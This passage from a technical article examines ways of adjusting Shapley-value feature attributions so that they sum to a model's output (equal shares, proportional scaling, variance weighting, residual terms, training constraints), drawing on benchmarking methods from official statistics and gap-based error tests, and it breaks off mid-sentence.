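The errors always sum to −g, so if the weights are all 1/d, the second term is −2g²/d no matter which entries are wrong. If the weights are unequal, the second term depends on which entries are wrong, and for some true values the adjustment increases the total squared error. For example, if the raw list is the same as before but the true values are 2, 1, 0.8 and −0.8, only C is wrong. Proportional scaling then raises the total squared error from 0.16 to 0.25, while equal shares lower it to 0.12.

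### How much error equal shares remove

The guaranteed reduction in squared error, g²/d, is often small. Suppose the raw errors for the d features are independent, with an average of zero and the same variance σ². The expected total squared error is then dσ². The gap g is minus the sum of the errors, so its expected square is also dσ², and the expected reduction is σ². Splitting the gap equally therefore removes 1/d of the expected total squared error, which is 25% with four features and about 1% with 96.

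For a particular list, the share removed is g²/(d Σeᵢ²), which reaches 100% only when every entry has the same error. In the example it is 3%, because almost all the error is in A. The adjustment tends to remove a larger share when errors go in the same direction. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected share is (1 + (d − 1)ρ)/d, so with 96 features, a correlation of 0.1 raises the expected share from 1% to 11%.

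Results from Jethani and colleagues allow a rough check of this arithmetic. They trained FastSHAP without the correction on two datasets and measured its average distance from the true Shapley values, with and without an equal share of the gap added to each feature afterwards. Distance is the square root of the total squared error, so if the errors were independent, adding equal shares would reduce it by about 4% with 12 features and 0.5% with 96.

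On the 96-feature dataset on company bankruptcy, the distance fell from 0.0408 to 0.0407, a drop about as small as the calculation predicts. On 12-feature US census data it fell by 19%, from 0.0501 to 0.0406, so the errors must have had a large common part. FastSHAP's training objective can produce such an error, as explained below.

Equal shares work better when we know where the error is. If only k entries can be wrong, dividing the gap among those k removes g²/k instead of g²/d. In the credit model of the first section, the 30-point gap left by raising one feature at a time came only from the interaction between income and history. Adding 15 points to each gives 45, −20 and 55, which are the exact Shapley values. But this requires knowing that debt had no part in the interaction, and we can't learn that from the gap alone.

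### Proportional scaling

Proportional scaling multiplies every entry by the target total divided by the raw sum. In the formula, each weight is the entry's share of the raw sum. The factor in the example is 3/2.6, or about 1.15. A remains twice B, and a zero would remain zero.

Rescaling is the right correction when every raw value is too small or too large by the same factor. For example, if raw values of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 are half the true ones, doubling them removes the whole error. Splitting the gap equally would add 0.375 to each value and leave most of the error.

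Scaling did well in the main example because the entry it changed most, the largest, happened to be too small and to have the largest error, though scaling still made B and C worse.

Scaling can greatly increase the error when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the true values are still 3, 1, 0 and −1, but the approximation returns 2, 1, −1.1 and −1.8. These sum to 0.1, so the factor is 30 and the adjusted values are 60, 30, −33 and −54. They add up to 3 as required, but the total squared error rises from 2.85 to 7,988. Dividing the gap equally instead adds 0.725 to each value and reduces the error to 0.75. If the raw sum were −0.1, the factor would be −30 and every sign would flip, and if the sum were zero, no factor would work.

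A large scaling factor is easy to miss afterwards because many displays show only the ranking or the relative lengths of bars, and scaling by a positive number changes neither. Even a reader who sees the numbers may take 60 and −54 for two strong effects that happen to offset each other, when the raw values were a modest 2 and −1.8.

One way to avoid the explosion is to divide the gap in proportion to the entries' absolute values. Here each entry would increase by 49% of its absolute value, giving 2.98, 1.49, −0.56 and −0.92. Zeros stay zero, and signs stay the same as long as the gap is smaller than the sum of the absolute values. The adjustment preserves the ratio between two entries of the same sign but changes the ratio between a positive and a negative entry.

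### Shares weighted by variance

Some software estimates a feature's attribution by averaging its contributions over random subsets, as the course notes *SHAP Computation* describe. The variation between draws indicates how uncertain the average is, so the software can assign more of the gap to the more uncertain attributions. Statisticians use the same idea when they adjust estimates to a known total.

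Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, describe a rule of this kind. Their method explains probabilities over several classes at once, but for a single output the weights reduce to

vᵢ = sᵢ² / (ε × max s²),  wᵢ = vᵢ / (1 + Σvⱼ),

where sᵢ² is the variance of feature i's sampled contributions, max s² is the largest of these variances and ε is 0.000001. The 1 in the denominator makes the weights sum to slightly less than 1, so less than a millionth of the gap remains. The formula comes out of a least-squares problem that penalizes the remaining gap and also penalizes each change in proportion to its size squared over the entry's variance. Noé and colleagues considered equal shares but rejected them because they would move every entry by the same amount, however uncertain it was.

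Noé and colleagues modeled this rule on the source code of SHAP's sampling explainer, which spreads its sampling error over the features in a similar way. Users could easily be unaware of this step, because SHAP's documentation for the explainer doesn't mention a correction. According to the documentation, each row of values sums to the model's output minus its expected value. Because of this correction, a correct sum is no evidence that the sample was large enough, as with KernelSHAP.

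Suppose the variances for A to D in the example are 0.9, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.02. A then gets 90% of the gap, and the total squared error falls to 0.63, the lowest in the table. The approach relies on the variances being informative. If A's variance were 0.02 and D's were 0.9, most of the correction would go to D, and the error would rise to 1.47.

When the errors are independent, average zero and have known variances, weighting by variance reduces the expected squared error of every uncertain entry, not just the total. Equal shares, by contrast, make an entry less accurate on average if its variance is less than half the mean variance. A precise estimate among several noisy ones loses accuracy under equal shares but hardly changes under variance weighting. If the model ignores a feature, all of that feature's sampled contributions are zero, so their variance is zero and variance weighting leaves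 the feature's attribution at zero.

The gap should be divided in proportion to the variance of each feature's average, which also depends on the number of draws. Noé and colleagues' printed formula uses the variance of single draws, even though their sampler takes more draws for noisier features. Suppose one feature's draws have a standard deviation of 4 and another's have 1. The sampler will take about four times as many draws for the first, so the variances of the averages have a ratio of 4 to 1. The first feature should therefore get 80% of the gap, but the printed formula gives it 94%.

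Sampling variance also doesn't measure systematic errors. If the gap comes from a mismatch between log-odds and probability, more draws will shrink every variance but won't close the gap. The rule will still divide the whole gap among the features, and most of it will go to those whose estimates happen to vary most between draws.

### A residual term

Software can also leave the raw attributions unchanged and report the gap as an additional entry. In the formula, this entry starts at zero and has a weight of 1, while every feature has a weight of 0. The example list becomes 2, 1, 0.4 and −0.8, plus 0.4 unexplained. Error nodes in replacement models work the same way.

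A residual term leaves the raw list unchanged, including its mistakes. A reader who has the residual can still apply equal shares or scaling later. Someone who has only the adjusted list cannot in general work out what the gap was.

However, the residual is a poor measure of how large the errors are. In the example, the residual of 0.4 is 13% of the target total, but A alone is wrong by 1. The overestimates of C and D cancel part of the underestimate of A.

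Some software leaves the gap open. plexusone, which publishes a sampling explainer for the programming language Go, warns users that the values may not sum exactly to the prediction minus the base value. Users can still calculate the residual by subtracting the sum of the values from that difference, though this is less convenient than seeing it in the output.

### A constraint during training

When a neural network produces the attributions, developers can build additivity into its training instead of correcting the attributions afterwards. There may then be no unadjusted explanation to compare against, so it is more useful to test whether the constraint makes the trained network more accurate.

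FastSHAP learns from random subsets of features. For each subset S, the training loss compares the model's change in output with the sum of the predicted attributions of the features in S:

( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ )².

KernelSHAP solves the same kind of regression separately for each input. The random subsets never include the full set of features, so this loss does not directly require the attributions to sum to the target total. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* that this biases the objective, and that FastSHAP's predictions need the equal-shares correction.

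The weights in the loss depend only on how many features a subset contains, so the loss treats all features alike. The best unconstrained answer therefore differs from the true Shapley values by the same amount for every feature.

In the credit model, the unconstrained answer is 39 for income, −26 for debt and 49 for history. These sum to 62, leaving a gap of 18. Splitting the gap equally adds 6 to each, giving 45, −20 and 55, which are exactly right. The same rule distorted the number for debt when the gap came from raising one feature at a time. So even for the same model, an equal split can correct the raw numbers exactly or make them worse, depending on how they were calculated.

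A trained network also makes its own errors, which may not be uniform. Jethani and colleagues therefore compared three ways of using the correction. They ran KernelSHAP until it converged to get the true Shapley values. The table gives the average distance from those values, so lower is better.

| Use of equal shares in FastSHAP | Census, 12 features | Bankruptcy, 96 features |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |
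| Only after training | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| During and after training | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |

Using the correction during training reduced the distance by 54% on the census data and 28% on the bankruptcy data. On the bankruptcy data, applying it only after training made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from what the network learned. A plausible explanation is that the correction removes any common shift from the predictions before the loss is computed, so the network can use its capacity to learn the differences between attributions instead of their overall level.

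Applying the correction before computing the loss makes the gap a less reliable warning sign. Adding 100 to every raw prediction then leaves the loss unchanged, so training does nothing to make the raw output add up, and a large raw gap may coexist with accurate corrected attributions. The gap is more informative when the network was trained without the correction, although part of it may then come from the biased objective.

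Jethani and colleagues also tried a softer constraint, a penalty that adds γ times the squared gap to the loss. As γ grows, the penalty approaches a strict requirement, but very large values make training fail. With the γ of 0.1 they tested, even perfect training would close only about a quarter of the 18-point gap in the credit model. In their experiments, the penalty usually made the attributions less accurate. Without any equal-shares correction, it raised the distance from 0.0501 to 0.0513 on the census data and from 0.0408 to 0.0474 on the bankruptcy data. They left the penalty out of their main experiments.

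The FastSHAP researchers used neither the penalty nor equal shares for images. FastSHAP gave each of 196 image regions an attribution, and the researchers removed regions in order of importance to see how quickly a classifier's accuracy fell. FastSHAP beat all seven other methods on both image datasets, narrowly in one case. This test cannot show whether equal shares would have helped, because it depends only on the order of the regions, and adding the same amount to every region's attribution does not change that order. A correction during training might have changed it, but the researchers do not report that comparison for images.

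Zhang and colleagues instead build the target total into the training examples. Their explainer, SimSHAP, learns from noisy estimates of the Shapley values. Each estimate starts by dividing the target total equally among the d features. For every sampled subset S, it adds (d − |S|) times the subset's output to each feature in S and subtracts |S| times that output from each feature outside S, with both amounts scaled by the same factor. These additions and subtractions cancel, so every training example adds up exactly, however noisy its individual entries are. SimSHAP doesn't correct the network's predictions, so a gap in its output is a prediction error, unlike the raw gap of a network trained with FastSHAP's correction.

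*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) makes the explanation part of the model. Its method, ViaSHAP, trains a network that computes a contribution for each feature and then adds the contributions to get its prediction. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a weight β times a loss like FastSHAP's, except that it uses the network's own output on partly hidden inputs instead of another model's.

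In an ablation study of ViaSHAP, which changed one part of the method at a time, an additivity constraint had no significant effect on the predictions or the accuracy of the explanations. This seems to conflict with FastSHAP's results, but the constraint has much less to correct in ViaSHAP. The contributions already sum to the output, so the only possible gap is the negative of the network's output at the baseline, which is the same for every input. The finding therefore does not imply that a constraint is useless for an explainer trained on a separate model.

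The weight β mattered more. Raising it made the Shapley values more accurate without harming the predictions, until it became extremely large, around 200 times or more. This suggests that checking the sums of many subsets contributed more to accuracy than enforcing the overall total.

The main experiments also show that a correct sum guarantees little. Alkhatib and colleagues trained ViaSHAP on 25 tabular datasets, using 32 sampled subsets per example and a β of 10. They compared its contributions with Shapley values from KernelSHAP, again run until it converged. One of their measures was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

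For the version of ViaSHAP with the best predictions overall, the similarity between its contributions and the Shapley values averaged 0.97 on a particle physics dataset but only 0.47 on a dataset called MC1. The contributions summed to the model's output in both cases. On MC1, this version also predicted better than the six other models in the comparison, with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A user could not have told from the sum or the quality of the predictions that the contributions on MC1 were so far from the Shapley values.

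## What official statistics knows about forcing agreement

Statistical offices were adjusting detailed figures to match trusted totals long before anyone tried to explain a machine-learning model. They call this *benchmarking*, and statisticians have worked out when it makes the detailed figures more accurate. Much of the theory comes from *small area estimation*, which produces figures for places or groups that a survey barely sampled.

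### Four counties and a state total

*Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (Datta and Ghosh, 2012) explains that governments usually design a survey to be accurate for a whole state, then need figures for its counties from the same data. A *direct estimate*, which uses only the people sampled in one area, can be very noisy. *A Two-Stage Bayesian Small Area Estimation Approach for Proportions* (Hogg, Cameron and colleagues, 2023) describes an Australian health survey that sampled between 5 and 13 people per small area. About half of the direct estimates for characteristics such as smoking were missing or unstable, and the unstable ones were often exactly 0% or 100%.

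Statisticians steady such figures with a regression on other data, such as tax records. In the standard model, which Fay and Herriot published in 1979, the direct estimate for area i is yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ and the true value is θᵢ = xᵢβ + uᵢ. Here xᵢβ is the regression prediction, eᵢ is the sampling error with variance Dᵢ, and uᵢ is the regression's own error with variance A. The model-based estimate is a compromise between the two sources:

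mᵢ = (1 − Bᵢ) yᵢ + Bᵢ xᵢβ, with Bᵢ = Dᵢ / (Dᵢ + A).

The noisier the direct estimate, the more weight goes to the regression. The table shows this for an invented state with four counties. The figures are numbers of children in poverty, and the regression has a typical error of 100.

| County | Direct estimate (standard error) | Regression prediction | Model-based estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
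| North | 2,000 (50) | 1,900 | 1,980 | 2,010 |
| East | 1,100 (100) | 900 | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| South | 500 (200) | 750 | 700 | 770 |
| West | 1,000 (300) | 500 | 550 | 630 |
| Sum | 4,600 | 4,050 | 4,230 | 4,470 |

The direct estimate for West is wrong by 370 children and the model-based one by only 80. But suppose the state also has a complete count of 4,470 children from another source, with no breakdown by area. The model-based estimates add up to 240 fewer.

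### Formulas for spreading the difference

*Ratio benchmarking*, the proportional scaling of the previous section, multiplies every estimate by the trusted total T divided by the sum of the estimates. It is simple and popular. *A Computationally Efficient Approach to Fully Bayesian Benchmarking* (Okonek and Wakefield, 2022) reports that the United Nations uses a version of it for regional estimates of child mortality. The method is safer for counts than for attributions because counts are never negative, so they can't cancel to a sum near zero and make the scaling factor extremely large.

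Datta, Ghosh, Steorts and Maples proposed a more general rule in 2011. It chooses the adjusted values aᵢ that minimize the expected loss Σφᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ)², subject to Σaᵢ = T, where the φᵢ are weights that the user picks. The answer is

aᵢ = mᵢ + [ (1/φᵢ) / Σ(1/φⱼ) ] × g,

where g is the gap, here 240. A large φᵢ makes it costly to move area i, so that area receives a small share.

Three of the adjustments from the previous section are special cases. Setting every φᵢ to 1 gives equal shares, and setting φᵢ to one over the estimate's variance gives shares weighted by variance. Setting φᵢ to one over the estimate gives ratio benchmarking, which therefore makes sense if an estimate's variance is proportional to its size. In the example the reverse is true. If we ignore uncertainty about the regression coefficients, the model-based estimates have variances of 2,000 for North, 5,000 for East, 8,000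 for South and 9,000 for West, so the largest county has the most precise estimate.

| County | Ratio | Equal shares | Weighted by variance | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2,092 | 2,040 | 2,000 | 2,010 |
| East | 1,057 | 1,060 | 1,050 | 1,060 |
| South | 740 | 760 | 780 | 770 |
| West | 581 | 610 | 640 | 630 |
| Total squared error (15,800 before) | 10,089 | 1,400 | 400 | |

Ratio benchmarking makes its largest change, 112 children, to the county whose estimate needed adjusting least. Pfeffermann (2013), in *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation*, objects that the method applies the same factor everywhere, regardless of how precise each estimate is. More data for a county therefore need not bring its published figure closer to the truth. Even if interviewers surveyed every family in North, the ratio would still change North's figure by the same percentage as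 the other counties' figures.

Okonek and Wakefield point out that the loss-based rule can produce a negative rate for a rare disease. Pfeffermann notes that the adjusted estimates also vary too little. The regression pulls unusual areas towards the average, and correcting the total does not undo this. Datta and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, which also requires the estimates to have a specified spread.

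### Leaving part of the gap open

In *inexact benchmarking*, the estimates only have to come close to the total. The rule described by Okonek and Wakefield adds a penalty of λ times the squared remaining gap to the loss, which changes the formula to

aᵢ = mᵢ + [ (1/φᵢ) / (1/λ + Σ(1/φⱼ)) ] × g.

As λ grows, this approaches exact benchmarking. A natural choice for 1/λ is the variance of the total. Suppose the state's count has a variance of 8,000, which is a standard error of about 89 children. With variance weighting, the counties then absorb 24,000/32,000 of the gap, or 180 children, and the published figures openly differ from the state total by 60. (The rule of Noé and colleagues in the previous section has the same form, with 1/λ close to zero.)

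Whether to treat the total as exact is an open question in many applications. Steorts and Ugarte (2014), in *Discussion of Single and Two-Stage Cross-Sectional and Time Series Benchmarking Procedures*, ask whether the constraints should be fixed or random. Okonek and Wakefield favor treating the total as inexact for HIV and child mortality in poorer countries, because the national figures are uncertain estimates.

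### A model that adds up by itself

*Small area estimation under a restriction* (Fuller, Qu and Wang, 2008) adds one explanatory variable to the regression so that no adjustment is needed. When the target is the plain sum of the direct estimates, this variable is the sampling variance Dᵢ.

The reason it works takes only a few lines. Weighted least squares picks the coefficients so that, for every explanatory variable c,

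Σ cᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ) / (A + Dᵢ) = 0.

Setting cᵢ = Dᵢ turns this into Σ Bᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢβ) = 0. Each term Bᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢβ) is the difference between the direct estimate yᵢ and the model-based estimate mᵢ, so the model-based estimates have the same sum as the direct ones.

The extra variable can also make up for one that the statistician left out, but Pfeffermann states that the two must correlate strongly enough. If rural counties are poorer than the regression predicts and also have small samples, sampling variance stands in for being rural and the estimates improve. Sampling variance can't make up for missing information about a factory closure in one well-sampled county, although the estimates still add up just as exactly.

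Simulations support this. Fuller and colleagues found that the augmented model had a lower mean squared error than the ordinary one when the model was wrong, and a very slightly higher one when it was right. You, Rao and Hidiroglou compared the augmented model with the ordinary one and with another self-benchmarking method. Leaving out an important variable significantly increased the error of all three, unless the added variable almost made up for the omission.

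### When benchmarking makes estimates more accurate

Some reasons for benchmarking have nothing to do with accuracy. Steorts and Ghosh (2013), in *On Estimation of Mean Squared Errors of Benchmarked Empirical Bayes Estimators*, say that agreement with the direct estimates is often "a political necessity" for convincing legislators. Governments also use these figures to divide money, and it is awkward if counties' shares of a state budget don't add up to the budget. The argument that benchmarking also improves the county figures has three premises, any of which can be false.

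**The total is more reliable than the sum of the parts.** As with attributions, equal shares reduce the total squared error only if the target is closer to the truth than the raw sum. In the example, they help as long as the state's count is wrong by less than 240. Pfeffermann describes work by Nandram and Sayit in which precision improved most when the total was completely known, and not at all when the analyst knew nothing about it.

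**The total has to contain information that the model did not use.** Statisticians distinguish external totals, which come from another source, from internal totals, which are sums of the survey's own direct estimates. *Benchmarking Small Area Estimators* (Bell, Datta and Ghosh, 2012) derives the best linear adjustments for both. Okonek and Wakefield warn that adjusting to an internal total understates the uncertainty because it uses the same data twice.

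Steorts and Ghosh calculate what benchmarking to an internal total costs when the model is right. They study the equal shift and find that it adds the same amount to every area's mean squared error:

Σ wᵢ²Bᵢ²Vᵢ − Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼBᵢBⱼhᵢⱼ.

In this formula, wᵢ is the area's weight in the total, Vᵢ is A + Dᵢ, and hᵢⱼ reflects uncertainty about the regression coefficients. The expression is the variance of the gap. If the model is correct, its estimates already make the best use of the survey data, so their remaining errors are unrelated to the gap, and adding a share of the gap to each estimate only adds noise. The resulting increase in mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/m for m areas, as long as the total isn't dominated by a few of them. For US state poverty rates in 1997, the increase was 0.025 for each state, which is small compared with the mean squared errors.

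Someone who fully trusted the model would have no statistical reason to benchmark it to an internal total. As Fuller and colleagues note, imposing the restriction implies that the model may be wrong. It is wrong in the four counties, where its sum is off by 240. The survey's own total of 4,600 is off by only 130, so even shifting every county's estimate equally to match that total reduces the total squared error from 15,800 to 5,625.

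The county estimates may share an error. If a recession started after the government collected the tax data, for example, all four might be too low. Spreading 240 children over the counties would then move every estimate in the right direction.

Suppose instead that the estimates for North, East and South were right and a factory closure had put all 240 missing children in West. Dividing the 240 equally would make the three correct estimates 60 too high and leave West's 180 too low. The total squared error would still fall, from 57,600 to 43,200, but three of the four counties would have worse estimates than before.

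The reduction in error depends on this premise. By the formula from the previous section, with an exact total and 50 areas, equal shares remove 2% of the expected squared error if the errors are independent and 51% if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5.

### Current practice

The most recent methods build the total into the model from the start. *Benchmarking Priors* (Bhowmick, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian model, which starts with a prior distribution over the possible values for all areas and updates it with the survey data. The prior gives zero probability to any set of values that doesn't add up to the total. Every set of values drawn from the updated distribution therefore adds up to the total, which constrains both the estimates and their uncertainty intervals.

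They tested the method on simulated data with 20, 40 or 100 areas, using the true total as the benchmark. They compared it with an ordinary model and with a later adjustment that divided the gap in proportion to each area's sampling variance. The table gives the mean squared errors for 40 areas, averaged over 500 simulated surveys.

| Fitted model | No benchmarking | Adjusted afterwards | Total built into the prior |
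|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7.60 | 7.25 | 7.47 |
| Three explanatory variables missing | 8.88 | 8.34 | 7.23 |

Adjusting afterwards lowered the error by about 5% with the correct model and 6% with the wrong one. Building the total into the prior lowered it by only 2% with the correct model but by 19% with the wrong one. Unlike a later adjustment, a constraint on the prior also affects the regression coefficients. FastSHAP's equal-shares correction likewise helped more during training than afterwards.

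However, this simulation is close to the best case for benchmarking. The fitted regression has no constant term, and the three missing variables together contribute about 6 points to the average area, with much smaller differences between areas. Leaving them out therefore creates a large shared error, although the remaining variables can absorb part of it. In a third test, Bhowmick and colleagues left out the same variables but added two irrelevant ones whose values stay close to 2 and 4. The gain over the ordinary model fell to between 4% and 12%. A likely reason is that nearly constant variables can substitute for the missing constant term, which leaves less shared error for benchmarking to correct.

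Their application to real data is harder to judge. For 1999, the ordinary model's state estimates implied that 14.76% of American school-age children were poor, while the national survey figure was 15.9%. The new method matched 15.9% exactly and raised the estimates more in states with higher poverty. But nobody knows the true state rates, so we can't tell from the match how accurate the state estimates are. It is also unclear whether the national figure counts as external, since Steorts and Ghosh report that the state figures in those years came from the same survey. The new method also gave smaller standard errors for most states, but it treats the national figure as free of error.

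In a follow-up paper, *Fully Bayesian Benchmarking for Small Area Models with Count Data*, Bhowmick, Roy and colleagues (2026) extend the method to models that work with the logarithms of counts. They stress that adjusting the logarithms to satisfy a linear constraint does not make the counts add up. The same problem arises when software explains log-odds but users want contributions to a probability.

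The results also depend on the scale and the number of areas. With a correct model, 100 areas and one total, benchmarking lowered the median squared error of the area figures on the original scale by 15%, from 3.25 to 2.77, but slightly raised it on the log scale, from 0.567 to 0.584. A few large areas dominate the total, so the total mostly constrains those areas, and on the log scale they count no more than the others. With 20 areas, benchmarking lowered the error on the original scale by 77%. Bhowmick and colleagues explain that a fixed set of totals contains relatively less information about each area as the number of areas grows.

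### Preserving movement, or using what is known about the errors

Economists face a similar problem when quarterly figures don't add up to a more reliable annual one. They usually care most about the change from one quarter to the next, and a method that Frank Denton published in 1971 is designed to preserve it. If cₜ is the correction to quarter t, the method minimizes

Σ (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)²,

subject to each year's quarters adding up to the annual total. (This is the version common today, which drops an assumption Denton made about the quarter before the series begins.)

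Suppose a quarterly indicator stands at 100 for two years, and the annual totals are 400 and 444. Scaling each year separately gives four quarters of 100 and four of 111. The economy then appears to jump by 11 between the two years, though neither source contains that jump. Denton's method gives 97.5, 98.5, 100.5 and 103.5 for the first year and 107.5, 110.5, 112.5 and 113.5 for the second. Both years add up and no step is larger than 4, but the method changes the first year's quarters even though they already had the right sum.

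This method makes sense because errors in neighboring quarters tend to be similar. Income, debt and credit history have no natural order, so their attributions have no movement to preserve. Words in a sentence do have an order, but "not" can matter a great deal while the words beside it hardly matter.

Forecasters have an idea that is more useful for explanations. A retailer may forecast sales separately for each shop and for the whole company, and the shop forecasts will rarely add up to the company forecast. Minimum-trace reconciliation, which Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman developed, chooses the adjustment that minimizes the sum of the variances of all the forecast errors. It requires the errors' variances and covariances, which forecasters can estimate from past forecasts.

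In general this method moves the total as well as the parts. If the errors in the county example were independent and the state's count had a variance of 8,000, the counties would rise by 180 and the state figure would fall by 60, so that they would meet at 4,410. If the total is exact, only the parts move, and the share of the gap that entry i should receive is

wᵢ = Cov(εᵢ, Σεⱼ) / Var(Σεⱼ),

where εᵢ is the error in entry i. An entry gets a large share if its error tends to rise and fall with the error in the sum. For independent errors this reduces to weighting by variance. It gives equal shares if all the errors have the same variance and every pair has the same covariance. An entry whose error usually runs opposite to the total's should even move in the opposite direction to the others.

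### Whether explanations meet the conditions

Explanations easily meet the requirement of a reliable total. Anyone who can run the model can compute its output for the input and for the baseline with no error beyond rounding, which makes the total more accurate than any survey total. The only common exception is a baseline averaged over a sample of people, because the total is then exact for that sample but not for the population behind it. The total is also unreliable if it comes from an imitation model or uses the wrong scale.

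Every poor child lives in one county, so the true county figures must sum to the state's, whatever model the statistician uses. But the 30 interaction points in the credit model are more like children who live in two counties at once. Until someone assigns them by a rule, such as the Shapley value, income has no true figure that an adjustment could approach. If an applicant instead wants to know the effect of a small change in income, the true answers need not sum to the target, so the argument for benchmarking does not apply.

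Whether the total adds information depends on how the software computed the raw attributions. Integrated Gradients uses only gradients, so the total change in output is new information. Methods that change one feature at a time from the baseline never use the output for the complete input, so the total is new information there too. KernelSHAP already uses the total as a constraint, so the total adds no information.

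Even a new total is only one number, which is a minor limitation for four counties but a serious one for the thousands of pixels in a photo. Statistical offices often respond by requiring the estimates to match more totals.

The assumption that errors are shared is the one explanations most often violate. It holds perfectly for the bias in FastSHAP's training objective, but not for independent sampling noise, an ignored interaction or a missing share for word order.

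Statisticians have good reason to expect shared errors, because a recession or an outdated tax file affects many counties together. For explanations, a reason to expect shared errors has to come from the method that computed them. Without one, someone who adjusts attributions can rely only on the arithmetic guarantee of equal shares.

Statisticians seldom learn the true county figures, but a researcher explaining a model with few enough features can compute exact Shapley values for a sample of inputs and measure how the errors of a faster method vary together.

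In the credit model, raising one feature at a time gives income and history 15ih points too few each and gets debt exactly right, for every applicant. The covariance formula therefore assigns half the gap to income, half to history and nothing to debt. The same split gave the exact Shapley values in the previous section, but choosing it there required knowing that debt had no part in the error. Exact values for other applicants can show this. The method works this well because the model has only one interaction. In a neural network, the pattern of errors may change from one input to the next, so shares learned from some inputs could be wrong for others.

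## The gap as evidence of error

The size of the gap before adjustment is evidence about the accuracy of the raw attributions. If the true attributions sum to the target total, then the gap g is the sum of the raw errors with the sign reversed. A nonzero gap then proves that at least one raw attribution is wrong, but errors that cancel each other don't affect the gap.

Suppose the true attributions of features A to D are 3, 1, 0 and −1, and a method returns 0, 1, 3 and −1. The gap is zero, but the method has assigned A's whole contribution to C, and the total squared error is 18. The approximation used earlier for the same four features (2, 1, 0.4 and −0.8) had a gap of 0.4 but a total squared error of only 1.20. Choosing the list with the smaller gap would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

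Widely used software makes errors of this kind. Suppose a decision tree predicts 0 for people who meet neither of two conditions, 50 for people who meet one and 100 for people who meet both. Of its 1,000 training examples, 400 meet neither condition, 400 meet both, and 100 meet each condition alone. The average prediction is 50, so the target total for someone who meets both is 100 − 50 = 50. The conditions play identical roles, so each should get 25. But the path-dependent version of SHAP estimates the effect of a missing feature from the number of training examples that went down each branch. If the tree tests condition A first, this version gives A 32.5 and B 17.5. The errors of 7.5 and −7.5 cancel, so checking the sum can't reveal them. A tree that tests B first makes the same predictions but swaps the two numbers. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) acknowledges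 that path-dependent SHAP can explain equivalent trees differently, but says it is still the most common version because it is fast.

### Comparing the gap with sampling noise

When software estimates attributions from random samples, some gap is normal even if everything works. A standardized test divides the gap by the size that noise alone would typically give it:

z = g / SE(g), with SE(g) = √(Σ sᵢ²/nᵢ).

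Here sᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's sampled contributions and nᵢ is the number of draws. The formula assumes separate draws for each feature. If features share draws, the standard error also has to include the covariances between their sampled contributions.

In the credit model, a draw for income gives 30 or 60 points with equal probability, a draw for history gives 40 or 70, and a draw for debt always gives −20. The standard deviations are 15, 15 and 0. With 50 draws per feature, the standard error of the gap is 3 points. A gap of 2 points has a z-score of 0.67, so sampling error could easily account for it.

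Suppose a programming error gives the explainer the average debt instead of the applicant's. The explainer might return 48 for income, 0 for debt and 52 for history. These sum to 100, but the target is 80, so the gap is −20 and z is −6.7. Sampling noise almost never produces a value that extreme, so something else is wrong.

We can't identify the fault from a large z, because a target on the wrong scale or from the wrong baseline could produce the same gap as a fault in any of the three entries. Splitting the gap in proportion to variance would be especially harmful here, because debt is the one faulty entry and its contributions never vary between draws. The rule would leave debt at 0 and change income to 38 and history to 42, raising the total squared error from 418 to 618.

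A small z justifies even less, because large errors of opposite sign can cancel and leave a sum about the size that noise would produce. The estimates can also be too noisy for the test to detect much. With two draws per feature, the standard error is 15, and the same missing debt gives a z of only −1.3.

Very large samples can make even a small gap set off an alarm. With 45,000 draws per feature, the standard error is 0.1, so a gap of half a point gives a z of 5 even though it is less than 1% of the total. It therefore helps to report the gap in points alongside z. The alarm threshold also has to account for the number of explanations. The usual threshold of 1.96 flags 5% of correct calculations, so a lender that explains 10,000 decisions would get 500 false alarms. A threshold of 4 would give fewer than one on average.

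The gaps from many explanations are more informative together than any single gap. If the attribution errors are independent and average zero, the mean squared gap equals the expected total squared error. In the credit example, both are 9. A researcher can therefore estimate a sampler's accuracy without knowing any true attributions. The estimate will be too low if errors tend to cancel and too high if they tend to have the same sign, so I would trust it more for independent sampling noise than for a trained explainer's predictions.

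### Why the test fails after an adjustment

An adjusted list sums to the target whether its entries are right or wrong. For example, if the software divides the gap from the missing debt equally, the applicant sees 41.3, −6.7 and 45.3, which sum to 80. After adjustment, the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a real fault, is zero, because the gap is zero for every possible set of raw attributions. The gap's standard error is also zero, so z is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

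KernelSHAP and samplers that draw whole orders of features never produce a raw gap to test. SHAP's sampling explainer and the similar rule of Noé and colleagues do produce one, but the software then spreads it over the features. Just before that step, the software has both the gap and the variances, so it could compute z with almost no extra computation. It could then warn the user when the gap is too large to be sampling noise, the only kind of error this correction is designed for.

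### The additivity check in SHAP's tree explainer

SHAP's TreeExplainer computes attributions for models built from decision trees. Its algorithm is exact apart from rounding and uses no random sampling, so the right threshold for the gap is a small tolerance rather than a standard error. By default, the software adds the attributions to the expected output, compares the total with the model's output, and stops with an error if the two differ too much. According to SHAP's documentation, this check is quick and can catch unforeseen errors. Users can turn it off by setting check_additivity to false.

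The check only runs when the software explains the model's margin, its raw output before any conversion to a probability. TreeExplainer can also explain probabilities directly, and those attributions are supposed to sum too, but users have to check them by hand. Another library, Alibi, offers the same check as an option, and Seldon's *TreeSHAP* also restricts it to raw output. The restriction matters because conversions between scales are a common source of gaps.

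According to SHAP's *Release notes*, the developers added the check in November 2019. Their later fixes show how varied the causes of a failure can be:

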